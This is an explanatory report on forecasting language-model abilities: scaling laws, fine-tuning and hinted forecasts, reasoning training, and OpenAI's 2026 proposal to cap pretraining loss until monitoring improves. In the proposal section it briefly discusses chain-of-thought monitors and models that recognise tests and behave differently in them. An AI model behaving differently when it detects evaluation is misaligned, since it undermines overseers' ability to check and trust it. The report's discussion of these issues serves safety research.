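A forecast counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true point on the loss scale. Every forecast that used all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints was well inside that margin. But the margin is wide compared with the leads in the table. If loss follows a scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, reducing it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about 2.8 times as much compute, which is more than the lead on CoLA or CommonsenseQA. One forecast on GSM8K also narrowly failed, although an earlier one made with less compute had succeeded.

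Snell and colleagues also tried the method on APPS, a difficult set of programming problems that Meta's LLaMA 2 models almost never solved. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.16%. After fine-tuning the models, they predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction, because Meta trained no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

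The method can predict some abilities before they appear in ordinary prompting. But a fourfold lead is short, and Snell and colleagues contrast it with the thousandfold lead of OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, which started from models that already had some success. A developer also has to think of the ability first and collect training examples for it. To forecast a dangerous ability, the developer has to try to train a model to have it. Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already present or speeds up the learning of a new one, and they warn that it may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

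### What reasoning training adds

The same uncertainty surrounds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the training behind reasoning models. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

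The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the untrained ones overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training helps a model find its good answers sooner but adds no new kinds of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved an average of 23.5% of them in a single random attempt, and all 29 within 64 attempts. Much longer training did bring modest improvements in reasoning.

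Other experiments have produced abilities that models showed no sign of beforehand. The puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) are based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. The researchers invented a programming language for the puzzles, so no model could have learned it in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept any tape that contains a given sequence of colours. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts. If it made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which puts its average success rate below about 1 in 4,000.

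Sun and colleagues trained a model on 742 programming puzzles. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, failed because the model produced none. They then rewarded programs for the share of test cases they passed. This soon stopped helping, with almost no complete solutions, but it gave the model a starting point. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

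The original model might have shown some trace of the ability if given 100,000 attempts per puzzle, the limit Hu and colleagues used, but the ability was absent in ordinary use. In related experiments with simulations of bouncing balls, training carried over to harder and combined versions of a problem, but mostly not to versions that needed a new strategy.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) finds that about two thirds of the mathematics and coding studies it covers mainly report better results on the first attempt, and about one third report a wider range of solvable problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training might widen the range because a model that gets better at the small steps it can already do may be able to chain them into solutions it could not reach before. This fits the Manufactoria result, where credit for individual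 test cases came before complete solutions.

### Tools and longer computation

Tools and extra computation can raise a model's scores without changing its parameters. A model that might get the rank of a matrix wrong in text can find it with a short Python program. Sun and colleagues required the model to write the program itself, partly to rule out such shortcuts.

Extra computation can be used for longer reasoning or more attempts, but more attempts help only if there is a way to identify a correct answer. In the experiment with 29 problems, the original model's 64 attempts included a correct answer to every problem, but a user without an answer key might not know which answer was correct. When the task is writing code, a user can choose among the attempts by running automatic tests, and an attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked.

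### What a test result describes

A model's test score depends partly on its prompts, tools, number of attempts and any further training, all of which can improve after release. Sun and colleagues took a model Alibaba had already released and raised its score on the puzzles from zero to nearly 100%, with no new pretraining. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, users can still find better prompts and connect it to tools, but the developer decides whether they can fine-tune it.

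Testing a model can also take longer than making these improvements. CSET notes that almost a year passed after GPT-4's release before researchers had developed and run trials of whether it helped people plan biological attacks. The results of such a trial apply to the prompts and tools available at the time.

Before release, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on a dangerous task. If the copy still fails, this is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability than a failure when it is only prompted, but how strong depends on how well the testers trained the copy. Testers who had tried only ordinary reinforcement learning on the Manufactoria puzzles would have concluded that the model could not solve them, yet it learned to within several hundred training steps under a different reward scheme.

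## Forecasting abilities from loss and from smaller models

Before training a larger model, a developer can try to forecast the model's loss, its score on an existing benchmark, or an ability that nobody has thought to test for. Loss forecasts are often accurate. Score forecasts have improved, though most still need smaller models that already succeed some of the time on the benchmark. No method forecasts an ability that has no test, and most of the worry about new models is about such abilities.

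### Forecasting the loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known loss forecast. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models trained the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The law gave the loss at compute $C$ as $L(C) = aC^b + c$, where $b$ is negative and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

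Small training runs can produce misleading forecasts if the developer hasn't tuned them well. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the size of each update to the weights. With only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a reliable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and with 256 an accurate one.

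This is because good hyperparameter settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random combinations would therefore all miss 72% of the time for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. A badly tuned small model makes the whole curve wrong. Lourie and colleagues also warn that small errors compound when someone extends the curve a long way, and GPT-3 is more than 600 times the size of their largest model.

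### Equal loss, similar scores

A loss forecast would be more useful if models with the same loss could do the same things. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, provides the main evidence that they largely can. The researchers pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal loss had about equal scores, so a small model trained for a long time could match a larger one trained briefly. Published results for Meta's LLaMA models fitted the same pattern, except that the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss during the first tenth of its training.

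On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, the mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. The threshold was about the same for all four, which is surprising because they differ in language, subject and form of answer.

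Du and colleagues also tested models on RACE, a reading test with multiple-choice prompts much like MMLU's, and scores improved from the start. This counts against the idea that MMLU scores jump only because models learn the answer format. They suspect that MMLU is harder because RACE supplies a passage that contains the answer.

The threshold remained with continuous metrics. The probability of the right option on MMLU and C-Eval also started to rise when the loss fell below about 2.2. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but before the threshold no model did better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%. (This version adds up the squared errors on all the options: $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$.)

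Du and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Write $\eta$ for the threshold. If the loss follows a scaling law $L(N) = L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L_\infty$ is the lowest loss possible, a model needs at least

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

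parameters to have the ability. The answer is very sensitive to the threshold. Suppose that $L_\infty$ is 1.7 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, which are invented values. If the threshold is 2.15 instead of 2.2, the model has to be 2.9 times larger.

Nobody knows the loss threshold $\eta$ for an ability until some model has crossed it. Among models with a loss above 2.2, scores on GSM8K are flat, but they would also be flat on a test with a threshold of 1.9 or on one that no model will ever pass. Finding one threshold doesn't reveal the next, and Du and colleagues say that larger models may have no further thresholds. The 2.2 figure also applies only to their text and tokenizer, so another developer could not use it as a warning level.

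The link between loss and ability has exceptions too. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites an earlier finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Du and colleagues reply that the theory behind that finding covers models close to the lowest possible loss, and that most language models are far from that level.

The text used to measure the loss also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4, models with equal loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, whichever collection they had trained on. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models seemed much better than RedPajama models with the same loss. On another test, changing the text used to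 measure loss reversed which collection looked better. A developer can use loss to compare its own models if it keeps the training data fixed, but loss is much less reliable for comparing models from different companies.

### Probability on the wrong options

A developer who could forecast exactly how much probability the next model will give to the right answer still could not work out its multiple-choice score, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) show in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* A model spreads its probability over every token it knows, but the marking compares only the listed options, so the score also depends on the probability given to the wrong options. The table gives an invented question with two options; the rest of the probability goes to tokens that are not options.

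| Relative training compute | Probability of right option | Probability of wrong option | Loss on right option | Right option's share of the two | Brier score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 4.6 | 67% | 0.11 | Correct |
| 10 | 2% | 3% | 3.9 | 40% | 0.36 | Incorrect |
| 100 | 4% | 2% | 3.2 | 67% | 0.11 | Correct |

The loss on the right option falls by the same amount at each step, so its trend is easy to extrapolate. The answer is marked correct, then incorrect, then correct again, because the probability of the wrong option first rises faster than that of the right option and then falls. The Brier score also worsens before it improves.

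Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the logarithm of the probability of the right option as the score. That share fell to 40% when they divided the probability by the total for all the options, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

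Using the Brier score did not restore the lost predictability. This is an important qualification by Schaeffer of his own 2023 paper, which used the same score to turn jumps in LaMDA's results into smooth curves.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right option, so the changes need not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately. They found some support for this approach, because the probabilities of right and wrong options both tend to rise as compute increases. But among questions with the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

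### Forecasting scores from compute

Tasks with written answers avoid this difficulty, and OpenAI chose one for its second GPT-4 forecast. HumanEval is a set of Python programming problems, and a program checks each solution. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted the formula

$$-\text{mean}\,[\log(\text{pass rate})] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where the mean is over problems. It registered the predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one shown in OpenAI's published chart, and almost as good for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

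The forecast was impressive but narrow. It predicted an average of the logarithms of pass rates, which can differ from the share of problems that a model solves. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to 30%. The method also applied only to problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, so it could not forecast an ability that the small models lacked.

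OpenAI gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task on which performance remained hard to predict. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each question describes a bet and its outcome, and the model has to say whether the bet was worth taking given the odds. In the solved examples in the prompt, good bets always win and bad ones always lose, but the test question breaks that pattern. For example, someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. The right answer is still no, but a model that has learned to go by the outcome will say yes. Scores on this task had fallen as models grew, so extending the trend would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but its score rose.

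*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple, 2025) later applied a similar formula to more tasks. It assumes that the negative logarithm of a benchmark score follows a power law in compute, after adjusting multiple-choice scores for guessing. A curve of the same kind came close to the largest GPT-3 model's score on three-digit addition. The Apple researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on an easy science test and 5.6 on GSM8K.

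Krajewski and colleagues argue that this beats forecasting the loss first and then converting it into a score, because the errors of the two steps accumulate. But they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Like OpenAI, they predicted how an ability would grow after it had appeared.

A fixed formula also fails on tasks where scores level off or fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network trained on the past scores and losses of publicly available models. The network's average error was 2.0 points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for ordinary S-shaped curves.

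These averages may give too favourable an impression of tasks in general. When Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, scores fell, jumped, rose and then fell, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend. Small differences in method also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which differed in the number of answer choices and in other ways. The 39% is partly due to a strict definition, since a task counted only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. More flexible formulas would fit some of the others. Published forecasts are difficult to check because most of the more than 50 scaling papers that *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed leave out details needed to reproduce them.

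### Forecasting from other developers' models

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) pooled 77 public models from 21 families to fill the gaps between the model sizes in any one family. Families differ in how much they gain from the same compute, so the researchers first needed a common scale. They looked for a few underlying numbers that would account for most of the differences between the models' scores on standard benchmarks. One number, roughly a weighted average of all of a model's scores, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and three explained about 97%.

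Let $S$ stand for those three numbers. The method then has two parts:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha).$$

The first equation relates compute to general capability for models in family $f$, and its constants differ between families. The second converts general capability into a score on a new task and is the same for every family. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

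Ruan and colleagues tried this on four of the BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that, because otherwise too many of the weaker models were already nearly perfect. The scores followed steep but smooth curves instead of jumping, and the researchers could often predict where they would rise using models only slightly better than chance. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

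This is the best evidence that some emergent abilities were predictable from public information. The method can serve as a warning only if some of the weaker models do slightly better than chance and the forecaster can place the new model on the common scale, which requires testing it or at least some of the smaller models in its family.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used release dates instead of training compute, which most leading developers no longer publish. They predicted general capability from the date and then a benchmark score from general capability. They tested the method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of the best newer ones. The typical error was 8.2 points when they measured general capability from benchmarks, and 9.5 when they used ratings from a website where people compare two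 models' answers. Methods based on training compute had errors of 10.5 to 19.7 points. These figures are uncertain because only a few models were the best of their time.

The way testers run a model can matter more than the forecast error. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few simple tools, and it solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best public result with the same model was 62.2%. They therefore made two forecasts for January 2026: 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. They said both might be too low because they did not account for models that compute for longer before answering.

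### Forecasting from scores near zero

The methods described so far give little help while every small model scores close to zero. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get round this by making the test easier. They show a small model part of a worked solution, vary how much it sees, and then calculate what a larger model would score with no help at all. They write $C$ for the logarithm of compute and $H$ for the amount of help, and fit one formula to all the results:

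$$\text{score} = \max\big(F,\; B + (A-B)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big).$$

$F$ is the flat score of models that can't do the task, and $A$ and $B$ are the upper and lower limits of the curve. The method works because showing a model part of the solution raises its score much as more compute does. If seeing another quarter of the solution improves the score as much as ten times the compute, then a small model that sees three quarters of the solution scores as well as a model with a thousand times the compute that sees none.

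They tested this on GSM8K with Delphi, a series of open models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, every model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. When the researchers gave half the words of each solution as a hint, all but the very smallest scored above 7%. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models missed by 13 points. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

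This thousandfold lead is far longer than the two- to fourfold leads that Snell and colleagues achieved by fine-tuning. However, the most accurate forecasts used a demanding kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of every token. Of the simpler hints, one type gave forecasts that were much too low, and another gave forecasts that were much too high when the lead was more than tenfold. The average of the two was more accurate. With only one training run for each amount of compute, the average error was 10.2 points, and it fell to 3.3 when the researchers added runs with different seeds.

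van Adrichem and colleagues hope that safety teams will use the method to anticipate dangerous abilities, but they have not yet tried it on safety tests. It would require a worked solution to every problem, so someone would have to write out successful attacks before anyone could forecast when a model will manage them unaided.

### Why broad indices rise steadily

Researchers can also combine results from many tests into a single number. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a common scale. The testing organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Both measures can rise steadily while scores on individual tasks jump.

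To see why, suppose that a model with index $\theta$ succeeds on a task of difficulty $b$ with probability $\sigma(4(\theta - b))$. On a task of difficulty 5, models with indices of 4, 5 and 6 succeed 2%, 50% and 98% of the time. But if a collection contains equal numbers of tasks at every difficulty, the average score rises steadily, because each step in the index adds about the same number of tasks that the model can do. A time horizon works similarly, with task length in place of difficulty.

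A steady index is therefore not evidence against sudden abilities. A developer can use it to estimate how many more tasks the next model will manage, but can predict whether the model will manage a particular task only if someone already knows that task's difficulty. The single number for general capability in Ruan and colleagues' analysis also left about a fifth of the variation between models unexplained, enough for a model to be much better at programming, for example, than its general level suggests.

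These measures have limits for the most capable models. Pimpale and colleagues point out that an index built from benchmarks stops rising once models have mastered all of them. Ratings from head-to-head comparisons don't have this ceiling, but they only measure a model relative to the others in the pool. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in METR's collection, the results show that its time horizon is long but not how long. Adding harder tests is expensive. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, one attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 20 attempts would cost $60,000 to $100,000.

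### Abilities without a test

Every forecast of a model's score starts with a task that someone has already chosen. If nobody has thought of an ability, researchers have no questions to give smaller models, no solutions to use as hints and no task difficulty to place on an index. They are left with expert judgement, which has sometimes been badly wrong.

Du and colleagues recall that researchers once considered the word problems in GSM8K impossible for pretrained language models. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 92% of them, although OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in its training data. The sceptics were wrong partly because they had not foreseen chain-of-thought prompting, which made such problems solvable. Its effect could not have been predicted from a curve based on the older prompts. The University of Bath's prediction about complex reasoning likewise left out new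 training methods.

Forecasts can also be far too high. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary scaling law to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100% on a mathematics competition, but the model scored 12%. A developer that relied on such a forecast would prepare for an ability its model did not have.

Loss is the only quantity that developers can forecast without choosing a task. But justifying a limit based on loss would require evidence that models become dangerous at a particular loss, and no such evidence exists for an ability that nobody has tested.

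## OpenAI's loss figures and its proposal for common limits

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that proposes a limit of this kind. The essay gives the loss of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards and links some of the figures to abilities that the models turned out to have. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can monitor their models better, because he expects further powerful abilities as the loss falls and does not know what they will be.

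### The losses and the abilities

OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed snapshot of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The last column of the table converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct next token, assuming the losses use natural logarithms.

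| Loss (log-perplexity) | Model | Ability that Pachocki links to it | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation | 2.69 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Productive use of chain of thought | 2.48 | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | A model he does not name | Major results on open mathematical problems | 2.14 | 47% |
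| 0.68 to 0.7 | Future models | Further abilities, not yet known | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small differences in loss per token compound. Over ten tokens, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the real code about ten times the probability that GPT-3.5 does. These losses are far below the loss of 2.2 at which Du and colleagues saw MMLU scores start to rise, but their figure came from general English and Chinese text, and code is easier to predict.

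Pachocki also says that GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could learn from examples in the prompt. He gives no losses for these models because he thinks that, given their training data, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability.

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a compression program can store that token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so better prediction produces smaller files. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to 1.43 bits per token, and a loss of 0.76 to 1.10. In his view, this process creates latent abilities, which developers bring out by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. For example, GPT-4 turned out to be good at using chain of thought, and OpenAI then trained for it deliberately, which led to its reasoning models.

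Pachocki calls these abilities emergent, meaning that they came from better prediction and that nobody knew beforehand at what loss they would appear. He describes a sudden change only in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and after an upgrade to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

Steady progress could also have produced this burst of results, because an open problem counts as solved only when the whole proof is right. If a proof needs 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 0.5% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time succeeds on 36%. The results therefore aren't evidence of an abrupt change in the model at a loss of 0.76, though they are just as important and just as hard to foresee.

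### What Pachocki proposes

Pachocki prefers loss to benchmarks because it remains usable as models improve. Most modern tests would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely mastered the tests researchers used in GPT-2's day.

A limit on loss would also cover gains in training efficiency, which a limit on training compute would miss. If loss follows a simple power law with an exponent of 0.05, reducing it from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 14 times as much compute, or the same compute with training methods that are 14 times as efficient. A compute limit would prevent only the first. Tenobrus, a METR staff member posting in a personal capacity, makes this point in a comment quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Tenobrus is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure for slowing development but considers it much better than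 compute alone.

Pachocki worries most about more efficient methods. He thinks AI could do for pretraining research what it has just done for mathematics, and that an "avalanche" of advances could come as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but probably not fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and partly to automation, though AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

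Boaz Barak, the computer scientist who compared emergence to clearing a hurdle and who now works at OpenAI, summarised the argument in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. He said that clever ideas lower the loss, that models with a lower loss are better at producing clever ideas, and that it would be unwise to rush through this cycle until models are too capable for people to monitor and control.

The proposal has four parts:

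1. Developers agree on how to test models that reach the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and how to challenge the case for their safety, before anyone first uses them.
2. They set a first limit on development, based on loss and other measurements.
3. They specify an advance in understanding or monitoring AI behaviour that they must achieve before going past the limit.
4. Once they have achieved it, they set the next limit in the same way.

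Pachocki's example of such an advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of bad behaviour. He expects the main current methods of checking a model's aims to work less well as loss falls. He also expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

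He expects new abilities in the 0.68 to 0.7 range, but he doesn't propose that range or any other figure as the first limit. Reuters found that the proposal also leaves open what the monitoring advance is, how to measure it and who would verify it, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026). A vague monitoring target could make the limit meaningless, because a developer close to the limit would have a strong incentive to decide that its own monitoring was good enough.

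A loss limit would at least be easy for a developer to apply to its own models. The developer could forecast the final loss before training, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, then measure the loss at every checkpoint and stop training before the loss fell below the limit. Tests for dangerous abilities are slower and more expensive, and they detect only the abilities that testers look for.

### Whether the figures reveal thresholds

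The essay links abilities to losses after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees, and takes this as a reason for caution about the next range of losses. But four past abilities, all from one company's models, provide very little evidence that particular losses matter. The abilities would be in the same order if they were sorted by release date or research budget. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and ability are correlated in practice, but asks how much of this is because "everything is always improving over time".

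Even if loss is the cause, the figures don't show where any threshold is. The model that first produced major mathematical results had a loss of 0.76, but the ability might have appeared at any loss between that and the previous model's. Du and colleagues could locate their threshold more precisely because they had trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of text.

OpenAI could test the idea more directly by applying its latest post-training to several of its older base models, but the essay reports no such experiment. If only the models with a pretraining loss below about 0.8 then solved open problems, that would be good evidence that pretraining loss matters. If GPT-4's base model did nearly as well, post-training would explain the ability.

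The strongest evidence against treating loss as a general measure of ability comes from OpenAI's own models. Mowshowitz points out that their loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In his view, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as the much later GPT-5.5. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) welcomes the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still brings gains.

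If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's loss, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but could have allowed the reasoning models, including o3.

Some of the flatness may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI introduced another with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a tokenizer that produces fewer of them tends to raise the loss per token. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 250 tokens and GPT-4 has a loss of 0.91 on each, or 227.5 in total. If the new one cuts the same file into 230 tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well will have a loss of 0.99 per token and look no better than GPT-3.5. If OpenAI did not correct for the change, the figures could therefore hide real progress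 after GPT-4.

The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. If a sample contained 10,000 tokens and their individual penalties had a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of the average would be about 0.015, almost as large as the difference between 0.68 and 0.7. Comparisons between models would be more precise because every model predicts the same text. Even a larger sample of OpenAI's code would not show whether the same curve appears on other kinds of text.

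### What a limit on loss would miss

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of loss as a shared metric. The most serious for his proposal is that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. He writes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without lowering its loss. A limit could also use the "other measurements" he mentions, but he doesn't say what they should be.

The best argument for his approach is that post-training may only bring out abilities a base model already has, as Yue and colleagues concluded from their experiments. OpenAI had long been training models to reason, but the mathematical results came only with a better base model. In Sun and colleagues' Manufactoria experiment, however, post-training produced an ability that the model had shown no sign of before. A limit on loss might therefore slow the arrival of new abilities, but a model held at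 the limit might still gain more from post-training.

Another weakness he lists is that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers who say that a low score does not prove accuracy. For example, a model might give a probability of 99% to each of 999 tokens in a 1,000-token program, but only 1% to the remaining one. Its average loss would be very low, at 0.015, but it would probably get that token wrong, and the program might fail. A model can also learn a rare but dangerous skill with almost no change in its average loss, as the calculation based on Michaud and colleagues' theory showed.

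An older forum comment, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, makes a similar objection. It says GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing language models. Pachocki would partly agree, since he remembers GPT-3 for learning from examples. He values loss because he expects lower loss to bring abilities of that kind, even though the figure doesn't show which ones.

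Pachocki also points out that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. As models approach this floor, he expects smaller reductions in loss to bring larger gains in ability. If the floor were 0.5, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 27% of the avoidable loss. If it were 0.65, the same step would remove 64%. If developers spaced their limits evenly, the last few steps could therefore allow much larger gains in ability than the first.

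The remaining weakness is that developers' loss figures are hard to compare, because developers train on different data and measure loss on different text. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the choice of text can even reverse a comparison. A developer could therefore keep its measured loss above the limit by training on less text of the kind used to measure it.

### Replies from other developers and from METR

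Microsoft has reported a loss figure that can be compared directly with OpenAI's. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, supported OpenAI's disclosure and announced that MAI-2 Base had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data. In the statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Suleyman says this is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The comparison was possible because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use its data, which are unusually favourable conditions.

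Suleyman calls this access a special case and says that other developers will need different test data. He suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss in bits by the length of the original text in bytes instead of by the number of tokens. If the file in the tokenizer example is 1,000 bytes long, both models have a total loss of 227.5 nats, or 0.33 bits per byte, so the change of tokenizer does not affect the result. Using bits per byte would not solve the problem of choosing the text.

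Microsoft is also not an independent rival. It owns shares in OpenAI and has a licence to its models and products until 2032, according to *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. The article also describes what is apparently the model in question, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion at a time. Microsoft spent 38 days pretraining it on 16,000 Nvidia chips, and in October it was still in post-training. The finished model will help test Pachocki's idea. If loss largely determines ability, similar post-training should make it about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

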